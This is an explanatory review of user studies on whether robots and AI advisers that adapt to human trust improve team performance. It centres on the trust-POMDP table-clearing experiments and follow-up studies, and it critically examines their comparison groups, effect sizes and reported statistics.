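# Does adapting to human trust improve human-robot and human-AI teams? Evidence from user studies

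## What trust-aware adaptation is and how a study can test it

Trust-aware adaptation means designing robots and AI advisers to change their behavior according to how much a person currently trusts them. A robot might wait to handle breakable items until its human partner has watched it handle a few sturdy ones. A diagnostic program might add an explanation when a doctor has started to dismiss its advice. The idea grew out of human factors research, the study of how people work with machines. Researchers in that field have tried to determine the right level of operator trust since the 1980s, according to *How Much Trust is Enough?* (2026), because too much trust can lead people to misuse a machine and too little can lead them not to use a good one.

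Experiments can test whether trust-aware adaptation improves the work that people and machines do together, but the answer depends a good deal on what the adaptive system is compared with.

### Trust, reliance and calibration

In this report, trust is a person's belief that a system will help them reach their goal when the outcome is uncertain. This follows Lee and See's 2004 definition, which also requires that the person be vulnerable, meaning they have something to lose. *Agent-Based Simulation of Trust Development in Human-Robot Teams* (2026) quotes that definition in full. Reliance is the behavior of letting the system act or accepting its advice. Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the system's actual ability.

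A navigation app might be right nearly every time on motorways but only about half the time in an old town where the council keeps closing streets. A driver who thinks the app is just as good in the old town over-trusts it there, and if she follows it into a dead end, that is over-reliance. Another driver has had one bad afternoon in the old town and now thinks the app is useless everywhere. He under-trusts it on the motorway, and if he ignores a correct detour, that is under-reliance. A well-calibrated driver trusts the app a lot on the motorway and not much in the old town.

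A single number can't describe that last driver's trust. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) criticizes much of the research for asking people for one overall rating, even though calibration is a relation between trust and capability and shifts as people gain experience.

People's reliance on a system also doesn't always match their trust in it. Raees and Papangelis (2026) note in their review of the field, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, that a driver lost at night without a map may follow an app he thinks is poor. In an online game studied by Xie, Bodala and colleagues in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, 400 participants decided on each mission whether to leave a simulated drone alone or give up points to steer it themselves. Half believed that another person was steering the drone and half believed that a robot was, though the same software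 controlled it in both groups. People who thought they had a human partner reported more trust, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they handed over control. In the robot group, trust ratings alone also explained people's decisions less well than a model that added their estimates of the drone's skill and its tendency to take risks.

Researchers often blur the distinction between trust calibration and appropriate reliance. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) points out that they measure both in largely the same way, for example by counting how often users follow the AI's predictions. So a claim of "better trust calibration" may be based only on changes in users' behavior, without evidence about their beliefs.

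### The adaptive loop

An adaptive system observes the person, estimates their trust, chooses an action, and uses the result as its next observation.

Suppose a warehouse robot has to move a box of towels and a crate of glasses next to a worker it has never met. Half of all workers trust such robots and half are wary. On an empty run to the shelf, the robot's camera shows whether the worker walks along beside it. Wary workers do this half the time and trusting workers one time in ten. If this worker walks along, the odds that the worker is wary rise from even to five to one (0.5 × 0.5 against 0.5 × 0.1). If the worker stays put, the chance of wariness drops only to about 36%, so the robot is still unsure. The robot then picks an action, such as moving the towels first, and watches whether the worker lets it finish.

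To plan more than one move ahead, the robot needs a model of how trust rises or falls after a success or a failure, and another of how trust affects what the person does next. Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues (2018), in *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, learned both from data and put them into a planning model they call the trust-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard framework for planning when part of the situation is hidden, in this case the person's trust.

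Other designs compare trust with ability explicitly. Ding, Herbaut and Salinesi (2026), in *CRiDiT*, built a chatbot for hiring, legal and financial questions that computes a human trust estimate $H_t$ and an estimate $M_t$ of its own trustworthiness, both between 0 and 1, and takes the difference:

$$\Delta_t = H_t - M_t$$

If the gap exceeds a threshold, the chatbot treats the person as over-trusting. If the gap falls below minus that threshold, it treats the person as under-trusting. In both cases it shows a warning and changes the prompt to the underlying language model. With a threshold of 0.2, a person at 0.8 and a system at 0.5 have a gap of 0.3, so the chatbot would respond to over-trust.

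The subtraction is easy, but its inputs are uncertain because the system observes neither trust nor trustworthiness directly. In this chatbot, acceptances and rejections of its output make up about 85% of the trust estimate and self-reported ratings supply the rest, so the estimate mostly measures reliance. The trustworthiness estimate comes from a human observer's judgments about each step, which Ding and colleagues acknowledge are not measurements of output quality. Some experiments avoid estimating trust by asking people directly. In *Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025), people rated their trust in an AI adviser from 0 to 10 after every problem, and the adviser acted on that rating.

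### What studies measure

Robot experiments usually measure a task score, the time a team takes, and the intervention rate, which is how often the person stops the robot or takes over its task. A low intervention rate is good only when the robot would have succeeded on its own. If the robot was about to drop something, the person was right to step in.

In studies of AI advice, the most common measure is the accuracy of the person's final decision. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 16 reported accuracy, 13 reported over-reliance (following bad advice) and 8 reported under-reliance (rejecting good advice). At least five therefore measured over-reliance but not under-reliance. A system that only makes everyone more suspicious will look successful if judged by over-reliance alone.

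The definitions differ too. Srinivasan and Thomason have people answer before they see the advice and count only the cases where person and AI disagree:

$$\text{over-reliance} = \frac{\text{AI wrong, person switches to its answer}}{\text{AI wrong, person first disagreed}}$$

$$\text{under-reliance} = \frac{\text{AI right, person does not switch}}{\text{AI right, person first disagreed}}$$

An older convention, which Raees and Papangelis call the traditional view, counts every wrong final answer that follows wrong advice, even if the person had made the same mistake alone. Suppose an adviser is wrong ten times. In four cases the person had already picked the same wrong answer and kept it. In the other six the person first disagreed, but gave in three times. Over-reliance is 50% by the formula above (three of six) and 70% by the traditional count (seven of ten). Both figures are correct under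 their own definitions, but over-reliance rates aren't comparable between studies that use different definitions.

Studies usually measure trust with a questionnaire. Chen and colleagues used one with four items from Muir, an early researcher on trust in automation. People rate, on a seven-point scale, how far they can predict the robot's behavior from moment to moment, how far they can count on it to do its job, how much faith they have that it will cope with similar situations in future, and how much they trust it overall. The researchers average the four ratings into one score.

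### Why more trust is not a better result

Suppose a person is right 80% of the time alone and an adviser is right 60% of the time. If a friendly cue raises the person's trust until they accept all the advice, their accuracy falls to 60% while their score on a trust questionnaire goes up.

Chen and colleagues showed the same thing in a simulation. They gave a table-clearing robot a 90% chance of failing with a wine glass and computed two plans for it, one that maximized the task score and one that maximized human trust. Over 10,000 simulated runs, the trust-maximizing plan averaged −1.65 points and the score-maximizing plan averaged −1.36. The people in those runs were simulated using models based on human data, but the logic does not depend on the exact numbers. When a robot is likely to fail, the team does better if the person is ready to step in.

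There is still a case for caring about trust scores. Gonzalez, Donahue and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a science of human–AI teaming for decision making*, review evidence that trust correlates positively with team performance. We would expect this correlation if reliable systems both earn trust and produce good results, so it gives no reason to think that raising trust by other means will help. The review recommends judging teams on speed, accuracy and trust, along with how well they divide the work and recover from errors.

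### Comparisons, from lenient to strict

The simplest comparison is with a trust-blind baseline, a system whose behavior does not depend on the person's trust. Chen and colleagues' baseline robot went for the most valuable object first and was programmed as if people's trust in it never changed. If participants are randomly assigned to the two systems and the adaptive group does better, the adaptive system as a whole beats that baseline, but the result does not show that adapting to trust was the reason. The two robots also do their tasks in a different order, and the order alone might explain the difference.

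When a system adapts by showing a cue, such as a warning or an explanation, a study can add an always-on control group that gets the cue every time. Srinivasan and Thomason compared three groups, which got no explanations, explanations with every recommendation, or explanations only when the person's trust rating was 4 or lower. If the adaptive group does better than the always-on group, that rules out the possibility that more cues are simply better. The result could still mean that people prefer fewer cues, regardless of when they appear.

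A stricter test compares the adaptive robot with the best fixed policy, meaning the best behavior designers could choose in advance with the same knowledge of the task and of people in general. The warehouse robot shows why this comparison matters. Suppose the towels are worth 1 point and the glasses 4, and the robot never drops anything. The team gets nothing for an item the worker takes over. Trusting workers never interfere, while wary workers let the robot move the towels but take over the glasses, unless they have already seen it succeed with the towels. Assume for now that the adaptive robot always guesses trust correctly.

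| Robot's behavior | Trusting worker | Wary worker | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trust-blind: glasses first for everyone | 5 | 1 | 3 |
| Adaptive: glasses first if trusting, towels first if wary | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Best fixed policy: towels first for everyone | 5 | 5 | 5 |

The adaptive robot beats the trust-blind one by two points, but a fixed rule, "towels first", does equally well. The gain comes from knowing something about people in general and doesn't require estimating an individual's trust.

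Adaptation helps only when different people need different treatment. Suppose the glasses lose a point if they arrive second. A perfect adaptive robot then averages 4.5 points, and the fixed "towels first" robot averages 4. But a robot that sorts workers by whether they walk alongside it misclassifies half of the wary ones and averages 3.7, less than the fixed robot. The robot's estimate of trust has to be accurate enough that the points gained by adapting exceed those lost by misclassifying workers.

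A real tutoring system shows a similar pattern. Schmucker, Pachapurkar and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Feedback for One Million Students*, studied an online science tutor that offers help after a wrong answer. The tutor learned from past students which piece of help worked best for each question and then gave that help to everyone. Compared with random help in 166,000 live practice sessions, this raised success on the second attempt in all six courses, in biology from 58.5% to 68.3%. The researchers then used logged data to check whether fitting the help to the individual student would add anything. Out of 7,548 pieces of help, personalization significantly improved second-attempt success for three and estimated ability for one. The personalized policies relied on features such as ability and response time, and the researchers never tested them on live students. The policies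 did not use trust, but the same reasoning applies to it. If people respond alike, the option that works best overall also works best for each person.

*Learning Personalized Decision Support Policies* (Bhatt, Chen and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that learns which kind of support suits each person. On an image-labeling task, the better version of the tool beat every fixed kind of support and a policy based on a majority vote across earlier users. The researchers had corrupted the images so that different kinds of help worked for different animals, and each version had only five participants. On knowledge questions, with ten people per version, the tool beat unaided humans but did no better than always giving everyone the AI's answer.

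The strictest test of whether timing matters is a yoked control, which pairs each person in the comparison group with someone in the adaptive group. Both receive the same cues at the same moments, but the timing depends only on the adaptive partner's trust. If the adaptive group does better, the benefit must come from matching the cues to each person's trust.

This design can hide a benefit of adaptation when the copied help happens to suit the person who receives it. In *Effects of adaptive scaffolding on performance, cognitive load and engagement* (Faber, Dankbaar and colleagues, 2024), 62 medical students played an emergency-room game. One student in each pair got help that depended on their own play, and the other got a copy of it. The groups did not differ, but in 64.9% of the scenarios the copied help happened to match what the second student needed. The same could easily happen with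 trust. Many people start out wary of a new robot and relax as it succeeds, so one person's warnings would fit the next person fairly well.

In *A Comparison of a Brain-Based Adaptive System and a Manual Adaptable System*, Bailey, Scerbo and colleagues used yoking on a flight-style tracking task that switched between manual and automatic control according to the operator's brain activity. With 40 students, they found no significant effect on performance, although students prone to complacency kept better track of the situation with the adaptive version. A null result from so few people is weak evidence that adapting has no effect.

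A study with a yoked control still needs to compare the adaptive system with the best fixed policy. Badly timed cues can do harm, so an adaptive system may beat its yoked control and still do worse than a sensible rule that treats everyone the same.

### Study designs and effect size

In a between-group study, each person uses only one version of the system. In a within-person study, each person uses every version and serves as their own comparison, so the study needs fewer people. However, trust carries over between versions. Watching a careful robot succeed five times affects how much someone trusts the next robot, and varying the order of the versions only partly fixes this. Chen and colleagues chose separate groups for this reason, as did Srinivasan and Thomason.

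To compare gains across studies with different scoring systems, researchers use the effect size d, the difference between two group averages divided by the spread (standard deviation) within the groups. If the adaptive group averages 14 points, the other group averages 12, and the standard deviation within each group is 4, then d is 0.5. If the scores are bell-shaped, the average member of the adaptive group then does better than about 69% of the other group. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. Unlike the result of a significance test, d does not automatically grow with the number of participants, though in a small study it can be far from the true value. In within-person studies, where each person tries both conditions, some researchers divide by the standard deviation of people's changes instead, which can make the same gain look considerably larger.

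## The table-clearing experiments, online and with a real robot

*Planning with Trust for Human-Robot Collaboration* (Chen, Nikolaidis and colleagues, 2018) reports the first tests with people of the trust-POMDP, the planning model that treats trust as a hidden quantity. The tests used a table-clearing game, run once online and once with a real robot arm. Both times, people working with a robot that planned around trust scored higher than people working with one that ignored it. The team's longer paper, *Trust-Aware Decision Making for Human-Robot Collaboration*, reports the same two experiments and adds robots that sometimes fail.

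### The game

The table holds three sealed water bottles, a can of fish and a wine glass. On each of five turns the robot reaches for one object. The person sees which object it is and either lets the robot carry on or intervenes and moves the object by hand. The team then scores points:

| | Water bottle | Fish can | Wine glass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot succeeds | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Robot fails | 0 | −4 | −9 |
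| Person intervenes | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An intervention scores no points because the robot is meant to save the person effort. Dropping a bottle loses no points because the person can pick it up. Dropping the can or the glass loses points because the can would spill and the glass would break. A perfect round scores 8 points.

These payoffs make wary people behave very differently with different objects. Someone who thinks the robot has a probability $b$ of succeeding with the glass expects $3b - 9(1-b)$ points from letting it try, which is positive only if $b$ is above 75%. For the can, the break-even point is about 67%. Letting the robot try a bottle can never lose points, so the bottle has no break-even point.

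In both experiments the robot always succeeded. Participants knew the payoffs but didn't know the robot would never fail, so every intervention was an understandable mistake that lost the team points.

### How the robot models trust

Chen and colleagues hired participants on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, to learn how trust changes and how it affects what people do. Each participant rated their trust on Muir's questionnaire, watched a video of the robot reaching for an object, chose whether to intervene, watched a video of the result, and rated their trust again. This was repeated until the table was clear. The robot did not react to the participants. It followed an order from a prepared list in half the rounds and a random order in the other half.

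The longer paper reports 222 usable participants from two sessions, one in which the robot always succeeded and one in which it failed with high probability. The 2018 conference paper already reported both experiments, but it had data only from the first session, with 76 usable participants. So the robot in those experiments had learned from 76 people.

The model represents trust as a number $\theta$ from 1 to 7. After each turn it moves $\theta$ according to the event $e$, meaning the object and what happened to it, such as "the robot succeeded with a bottle" or "the person intervened on the glass":

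$$\theta_{t+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\alpha_e\,\theta_t + \beta_e,\ \sigma_e^2)$$

On average, new trust is the old trust multiplied by $\alpha_e$, plus $\beta_e$, and individuals vary around that average in a bell curve. Suppose that for a success with a bottle $\alpha_e$ is 0.8 and $\beta_e$ is 1.4 (invented numbers). A person at 3 then moves to 3.8 on average, and a person at 6 moves only to 6.2. The rules the researchers learned had roughly this shape. A success raised trust more in people who had little, a failure lowered trust more in people who had a lot, and an intervention left trust unchanged or slightly lower. The model also treats questionnaire scores as noisy readings of $\theta$, since people with the same underlying trust may answer differently.

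Another rule links trust to the choice to intervene. It uses the function $S(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$, which turns any number into a probability and turns zero into 50%:

$$b = S(\gamma_j\,\theta + \eta_j), \qquad P(\text{let the robot continue}) = S\big(b\,r^{S}_j + (1-b)\,r^{F}_j\big)$$

Trust determines $b$, the person's belief that the robot will succeed with object $j$, which weights the payoffs for success ($r^S_j$) and failure ($r^F_j$) from the table above. The researchers estimated $\gamma_j$ and $\eta_j$ for each object from the data. If someone believes the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding with the glass, the weighted payoff is $0.7 \times 3 - 0.3 \times 9 = -0.6$, and the person lets the robot continue about 35% of the time. At a 90% belief, the weighted payoff is 1.8, and the person lets it continue about 86% of the time.

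The robot never observes $\theta$. Participants kept filling in the questionnaire during the experiments, but the robot did not use their answers. Instead it keeps a probability $q(\theta)$ for each of the seven trust levels and updates all seven after every turn:

$$q'(\theta') \propto \sum_{\theta=1}^{7} p(\theta' \mid \theta, e)\; P(a \mid \theta, j)\; q(\theta)$$

The robot multiplies its current probability for each trust level by the chance that a person at that level would have taken the action $a$ that this person just took. It then applies the trust-change rule and rescales the results so that they add up to one.

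Standard planning software works out in advance which object the robot should take next for any state of the table and any set of probabilities. It aims for the highest expected score over the whole round, so the robot can pass up a valuable object now if that makes the person more willing to let it take that object later. A discount factor of 0.99 makes points worth 1% less for each turn of delay.

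### How much the trust term improves predictions

To test whether trust improves the model, Chen and colleagues also fitted a version without it, in which a person's belief $b$ about each object never changes. They compared the two by log-likelihood, which measures how probable people's actual choices are under a model (closer to zero is better). The model with trust scored −153.37 and the model without it −156.40.

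That difference is small. The 76 participants made 380 choices in total. Averaged over those choices, the scores correspond to the model with trust giving a typical choice a probability of about 66.8%, compared with 66.3% for the model without trust.

The model with trust also has more parameters, including an extra slope $\gamma_j$ for each of the three kinds of object. The Akaike criterion, a common correction for extra parameters, deducts one unit of log-likelihood per parameter. The deduction for those three slopes alone shrinks the gap from 3.03 to 0.03. The correction is only approximate here because the researchers used Bayesian estimation, but it suggests that these data barely distinguish the two models.

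The researchers attribute both models' low scores to large differences between people, but still conclude that trust improves the predictions. The raw choices give this conclusion some support, since people intervened less as their trust rose, and interventions on the glass dropped sharply among people who gave the robot the top rating.

A slightly better-fitting model can still change the robot's plan completely. If trust never changes, people are as likely to stop the robot at the glass on turn one as on turn five, so the order of the objects doesn't affect the expected number of points. Only the 1% discount breaks the tie, in favor of taking valuable objects early. The trust-blind robot, which the researchers call "myopic", therefore took the glass first, then the can, then the bottles. Under its model, if nobody intervenes, the discounted value of taking the glass first is only about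 a tenth of a point out of eight higher than that of taking the bottles first.

### One round with each robot

A participant might initially believe the robot has a 70% chance of succeeding with the glass. The trust-blind robot reaches for the glass first, and by the rule above this person intervenes about 65% of the time. An intervention earns nothing and keeps the person from seeing what the robot can do. The robot then reaches for the can, and the person may well intervene again. If the person intervenes both times, the round ends with 3 points, all from the bottles.

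The adaptive robot starts with a bottle. The person loses nothing if it fails, so they let it continue. The robot succeeds, the person's trust goes up a little, and the same thing happens with the other two bottles. The can comes fourth and the glass last. If by then the person thinks the robot has a 90% chance of succeeding with the glass, they let it continue about 86% of the time. If they let it clear both the can and the glass, the round ends with all 8 points.

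The percentages are made up, but they show where the adaptive robot's advantage should come from. Averaged over many such people, the trust-blind robot would earn about 1.1 points from the glass and the adaptive one about 2.6.

### Results with people

The researchers recruited 208 people for the online experiment and excluded seven who failed an attention check or left incomplete data. That left 101 people with the adaptive robot and 100 with the trust-blind one. Participants watched videos, as in the learning stage, and the adaptive group scored significantly higher (F(1,199) = 7.81, p = 0.006). The F statistic compares the difference between the groups with the variation within them. The p-value means that if the robots were equally good, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about six times in a thousand. People with the adaptive robot intervened 54% less often on the can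 and 31% less often on the glass.

In the lab, 20 people recruited at the researchers' university worked next to a real robot arm, ten with each version. To intervene, they pressed a button to stop the arm, then moved the object themselves. The adaptive group again scored higher (F(1,18) = 11.22, p = 0.004). Nobody in that group intervened on the can, and they intervened on the glass 71% less often than the trust-blind group.

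Those percentages are based on very few people. With ten participants per group and one glass each, a 71% reduction in interventions on the glass can only mean seven interventions in one group and two in the other, a difference of five people.

Relative to the spread of scores, the gap was also larger in the laboratory (d = 1.5) than online (d = 0.4). Chen and colleagues suggest that this is because some online participants paid little attention and because watching a video is different from standing next to a robot.

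The stakes were low in both settings. Lee and See's definition of trust requires that the person have something to lose, but participants received a flat fee of $1 online and $10 in the laboratory. An online participant who let the robot drop the glass would have lost only nine points in a game. It's hard to know how this affected the results. People might be more careless about a glass on a screen, or more willing to intervene when doing so takes only a click.

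### Why average trust looked the same in both groups

Average trust ratings rose similarly over the round in both groups. The adaptive robot's partners did not clearly report more trust than the other group, though we might expect them to if the robot works by building trust.

Chen and colleagues explain this with the primacy effect, in which people credit a performer more for early successes than for late ones. Many people stopped the trust-blind robot at the glass, and their trust stayed flat or fell a little. Those who let it continue saw it succeed at the hardest job on the first turn, and their trust jumped. On average, these jumps made up for the interventions. The real-robot data fit this explanation, most clearly for the can and the glass, where a success in the first two turns raised trust more than the same success later.

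The researchers refitted the model to the real-robot data, with separate trust-change rules for turns one and two and for turns three to five. The new plan moved the can from fourth place to second because, in the refitted model, an early success with a moderately risky object builds more trust than clearing another bottle. The glass still came last. They report no test of this plan on people.

Trust rose similarly for both robots, but the adaptive robot could still do better because it reached for the glass when people trusted it more. The trust-blind robot reached for the glass on turn one, when trust was lowest, while the adaptive robot waited until turn five, when trust was near its highest. The adaptive robot could therefore gain from this timing alone, without making people more trusting overall.

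### Did trust inference help, or only the order?

The adaptive robot estimated trust and also cleared the table in a different order from the comparison robot. No group worked with a robot that took the bottles first regardless of how people behaved, so the experiments can't separate the benefit of estimating trust from the benefit of a sensible order.

The structure of the game suggests that the order of the objects accounted for nearly all of the effect. The payoffs include no penalty for waiting. A fully trusting person earns 8 points whichever object comes first, and a wary person does better if the bottles come first. Starting with the bottles therefore suits both, just as one order did for the towels and glasses in the warehouse example. For someone in between, the best place for the can might depend on their trust.

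The robot also learns very little about a person's trust from the bottles, because nearly everyone lets it take them. Chen and colleagues found that people did so even when their trust was low, which makes the bottles a safe start. After three bottles, the robot's estimate for most people is therefore a forecast of how an average person responds to three successes. Two objects then remain, and once the robot has taken the can, only the glass is left. Live inference could change the robot's behavior if someone intervened on a bottle, or in the choice between can and glass on turn four. The researchers do not say how often, if ever, the robot departed from its usual order.

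A fixed order would have been easy to find and test. With three identical bottles there are only 20 possible orders, and the researchers could have scored them all with their own simulator. A third group of 100 online participants, at a dollar each, would have added about $100 in payments.

The robot's perfect record also limits the conclusions. Since every intervention was a mistake, anything that discouraged people from intervening would have raised the score, even a recorded message claiming that the robot never drops things. The experiments are evidence that the adaptive robot reduced under-reliance, but they provide no evidence about over-reliance, because a participant who trusted the robot blindly would have received the highest possible score.

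Chen and colleagues recognized part of this problem, noting that in this game a robot designed only to maximize trust would behave much like their trust-POMDP robot, and that experiments of this size would probably not show a statistically significant difference between the two. They compared them in simulation instead, and the trust-POMDP scored significantly higher over 10,000 runs, but with that many runs even a tiny difference becomes significant.

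### The case for the model

The researchers' main argument is that the robot computed the bottles-first order from the payoffs and data on how people react, without anyone specifying it. That order may look obvious in hindsight, but in a task with dozens of steps and less obvious risks, a planner with a model of trust could find the right order when a designer might not guess it.

They also argue that the same model produces different behavior when circumstances change. If the robot is likely to drop the glass, it plans to reach for the glass first, while people are still wary enough to stop it. In some simulated versions, the robot fails on purpose to lower a person's trust. A fixed rule such as "easy things first" would do harm in those cases.

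This is a good argument for using a model of trust to plan, but a weaker one for estimating each person's trust during the task, because a designer could run the planner once and install the best order for an average person in every robot. One of the simulated plans does depend on the individual. In that plan, the robot reaches for the can to see whether the person intervenes, then chooses between two routes. The human experiments did not include that situation.

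Modeling trust also makes planning more practical. A robot could try to predict what a person will do from everything that has happened so far, but the number of possible histories grows so quickly that planning soon becomes impractical. Trust compresses the history into one number. Chen and colleagues list as a limitation that all of a robot's abilities share that number. They add that they applied a single model of human behavior to every participant, and that a model which adapts to different types of people would be more appropriate. The single model is notable in a system meant to adapt to individuals, although the robot's trust estimates could still differ from person to person.

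They say they kept the game simple on purpose, to make it easier to study trust without other influences. That is reasonable for a first experiment, but the result needs confirmation in tasks where a fixed order isn't nearly optimal for everyone.

### Attempts to repeat the study

Nobody appears to have rerun either table-clearing experiment with people. The closest attempt is *Large Language Models as Zero-Shot Human Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (Zhang and Soh, 2023). Soh also helped design the trust-POMDP. Zhang and Soh replaced its learned model of human behavior with a language model, which read a written description of the game and predicted whether the person would intervene. They then simulated the resulting plans 10,000 times with the original team's code. The best language-model planner averaged 6.17 points out of a possible 8, the same as the trust-POMDP, and the simulated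 people intervened on the glass in 35.2% of rounds with both.

This shows that a general-purpose language model, with no data from the task, can lead to a plan as good as the one based on 76 or 222 participants. The simulation doesn't test whether real people behave like the simulated ones, because the simulated people came from the original study. Zhang and Soh also didn't simulate the trust-blind robot or a fixed bottles-first robot, so the comparison missing from the human experiments is missing here too.

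The same paper includes a new experiment with 65 people, who watched videos of a robot passing them dirty kitchen utensils. Each good handover of the spatula, the whisk or the scissors earned a point. The robot always dropped the knife, which lost the team ten points and ended the game, so the team did better if people did not trust the robot too much. If a person let the adaptive robot pass the spatula and the whisk, it deliberately failed to hand over the scissors as a warning. The trust-blind robot passed all three properly and then tried the knife. In that group, 21 of 33 people let it try, compared with 9 of 32 in the adaptive group. The average score was −4.24 in the trust-blind group and −1.88 in the adaptive group (F(1,63) = 4.302, p = 0.042).

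This experiment tested lowering trust, so it doesn't repeat the table-clearing result, but it does show something about how well a robot can infer trust from behavior. Of the 20 people who saw the robot botch the scissors, 18 intervened on the knife, so the warning worked. Five others had already intervened on the whisk. The robot's model predicted that they would not trust it with the knife either, so the robot offered the knife next. All five let it try, so the model was right that they distrusted the robot with the whisk but wrong that this would carry over to the knife. The five explained that the knife's handle was shaped like the spatula's, which the robot had passed without trouble, whereas the whisk's shorter handle looked harder to manage. They account for five of the nine knife failures in the adaptive group.

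The bottles-first strategy also depends on whether trust carries over between objects. In *Multi-Task Trust Transfer for Human-Robot Interaction* (2018), a study of a household robot and a simulated self-driving car, several researchers from the table-clearing team hypothesized that trust transfers more readily to easier tasks than to harder ones. If that is right, clearing three bottles successfully does little to build trust that the robot can handle a wine glass, and the team's revised plan, with the can second, makes more sense.

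Some evidence from another team supports this. In *Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy*, Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava (2024) had people supervise a simulated robot that collected objects from grocery shelves, some of them behind obstacles. They fitted a model with two levels of trust, low and high, to data from 33 participants. Low trust stayed low after a success on an easy object with an estimated probability of 1, but rose to high after a success on a hard one with a probability of 0.64. The estimate for easy objects is fairly precise (standard error 0.09), but the one for hard objects is very uncertain (0.27).

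Those numbers may not apply to table clearing, where they would mean that the bottles do nothing for a person who distrusts the robot. The grocery robot sometimes failed, and the model estimated that 82% of people began with high trust, so most of the low trust in those data probably came after people had seen a failure. Regaining trust after a failure may well be harder than earning it from a newcomer who has seen none, as the table-clearing robot had to do.

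## Experiments in which a person supervises the robot

In the table-clearing game, the person had nothing to do except watch the robot. Supervisors usually have other work, and they lose time when they watch a robot that would have succeeded without help. A robot that estimates how much its supervisor trusts it could save some of that time by earning enough trust that the supervisor stops checking, or by asking for help when the supervisor is likely to interrupt anyway.

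Researchers have tested both with people, and each time they report that the adaptive robot did better. Checks of the published numbers, where possible, suggest that a fixed rule could have produced much of the gain.

### The expected route or the cheap one

A robot's best plan can look wrong to the person watching, because the robot may have information the person lacks, such as which door is open. In *Trust-Aware Planning* (Zahedi, Verma and colleagues, 2023), a robot moved around a map on a screen, fetching coffee or traveling to a marked spot, while participants saw a different map from the one the robot used. The robot had two ways to run each errand. The expected plan was the best route on the participant's map, and the surprising plan was the best route on the robot's map, which the researchers treat as correct. The surprising plan was always more efficient for the robot, but on three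 of the four errands it looked impossible on the participant's map.

Each participant supervised ten rounds. At the start of a round they chose either to watch the robot, with the option of stopping it, or to label pictures for extra points. A finished errand earned 100 points, and labeling earned another 100. Stopping a robot that was going wrong earned 50, and a failed errand lost 200. If a watcher would catch every failure, a person who thinks the robot has more than a 60% chance of finishing should expect more points from labeling than from watching. Participants received $10 plus a bonus of up to $2 based on their points.

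After every round, participants filled in Muir's four-item trust questionnaire. The researchers rescaled the average score to between 0 and 1 and divided that range into four trust levels. The level determined which errand the robot ran next, and the adaptive robot also used it to choose a plan. Unlike the table-clearing robot, this robot did not have to infer trust from behavior.

To choose plans, the robot used a model of how trust moves between levels. In the model, an expected plan always raises trust by one level. A surprising plan raises it only if the supervisor isn't watching and just learns that the errand got done. Otherwise trust stays the same or falls:

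$$P(\text{up}) = 1-\omega, \qquad P(\text{same}) = \omega\,p, \qquad P(\text{down}) = \omega\,(1-p)$$

Here $\omega$ is the chance that a person at the current trust level watches, and $p$ is higher the closer the plan comes to what the person expected. The researchers set $p$ to 0 for the surprising plans, so in the model a supervisor who sees one always loses trust. They later estimated $\omega$ from participants who had worked with the non-adaptive robots. From the lowest trust level to the highest, these people watched in about 72%, 64%, 52% and 23% of rounds. In the model, a surprising plan would therefore lower trust with these same probabilities.

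The resulting policy used the expected plan at the two lower trust levels and the surprising plan at the two higher ones. Most of the model settings the researchers tried produced the same policy, so it did not depend on careful tuning. The costs below are based on the robot's map and count steps, plus extra for clearing or crossing rubble.

| Trust level | Errand | Cost of expected plan | Cost of surprising plan | Adaptive robot's choice |
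|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 0.25 | 1 | 8 | 6 | Expected |
| 0.25 to 0.5 | 2 | 12 | 6 | Expected |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 3 | 17 | 8 | Surprising |
| 0.75 to 1 | 4 | 500 | 19 | Surprising |

Zahedi and colleagues recruited 79 people, nearly all of them students in computer science and engineering. They assigned 24 to the adaptive robot, 18 to a robot that always took the expected route, 17 to one that always took the surprising route and 20 to one that picked at random.

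### Where the cost saving came from

The researchers added up the cost of the robot's routes and the time people spent monitoring, at three minutes per monitored round. The total averaged 156 with the adaptive robot and 3,170 with the robot that always took the expected route.

Nearly all of that twentyfold gap comes from errand 4. The always-expected robot's route cost 500 each time it ran that errand, and its average of 3,170 means it did so in about six rounds out of ten. If the expected route on that map had cost 30, those six rounds would have cost about 180 instead of 3,000. The experiment shows that a robot shouldn't take a route that costs 500 to avoid surprising someone who already trusts it, but the size of the saving depends on how the designers drew the map.

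A deeper problem with crediting the saving to trust adaptation is that each trust level had its own errand, so "take the surprising route when trust is above 0.5" and "take the surprising route on errands 3 and 4" are the same instruction. A robot that followed the second rule, with no information about trust, would have behaved identically in every round. Trust did determine which errand came next, but it did so in all four groups. In effect, the experiment compared three fixed rules, including the adaptive robot's, and a random one. The adaptive robot's rule was the best of the four in some respects.

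The researchers also claim a lower cost than the random robot's, but they don't claim a lower cost than that of the robot that always took the surprising route. That robot took the lower-cost route on every errand. It may well have had the lowest total cost, because the total, as they describe it, adds nothing for an errand that a worried supervisor cut short.

### Checking the cost test

The printed statistics for the cost comparison are inconsistent. Zahedi and colleagues report standard deviations of 4,044.63 for the always-expected group and 41.18 for the adaptive group, and a t statistic of 9.63. The t statistic is the difference between two averages divided by the standard error of that difference, so 9.63 would be very strong evidence that the groups' average costs differ.

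The researchers excluded some participants from this test and don't list the final group sizes. Their other test results imply that 52 people remained, with 18 in the adaptive robot's group, 13 in the always-surprising robot's, 11 in the random robot's and 10 in the always-expected robot's. With groups of 18 and 10, the reported averages and standard deviations give a t of about 3.2, or 2.4 if the test allows for the groups' very different spreads. Either result would still be significant, but much less impressive than the reported one.

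However, the standard deviation of 4,044.63 can't be right. The total cost of ten rounds could be at most about 5,030, which is ten errands at 500 each plus 30 minutes of monitoring. Ten totals between zero and 5,030 with a mean of 3,170 cannot have a standard deviation above about 2,600.

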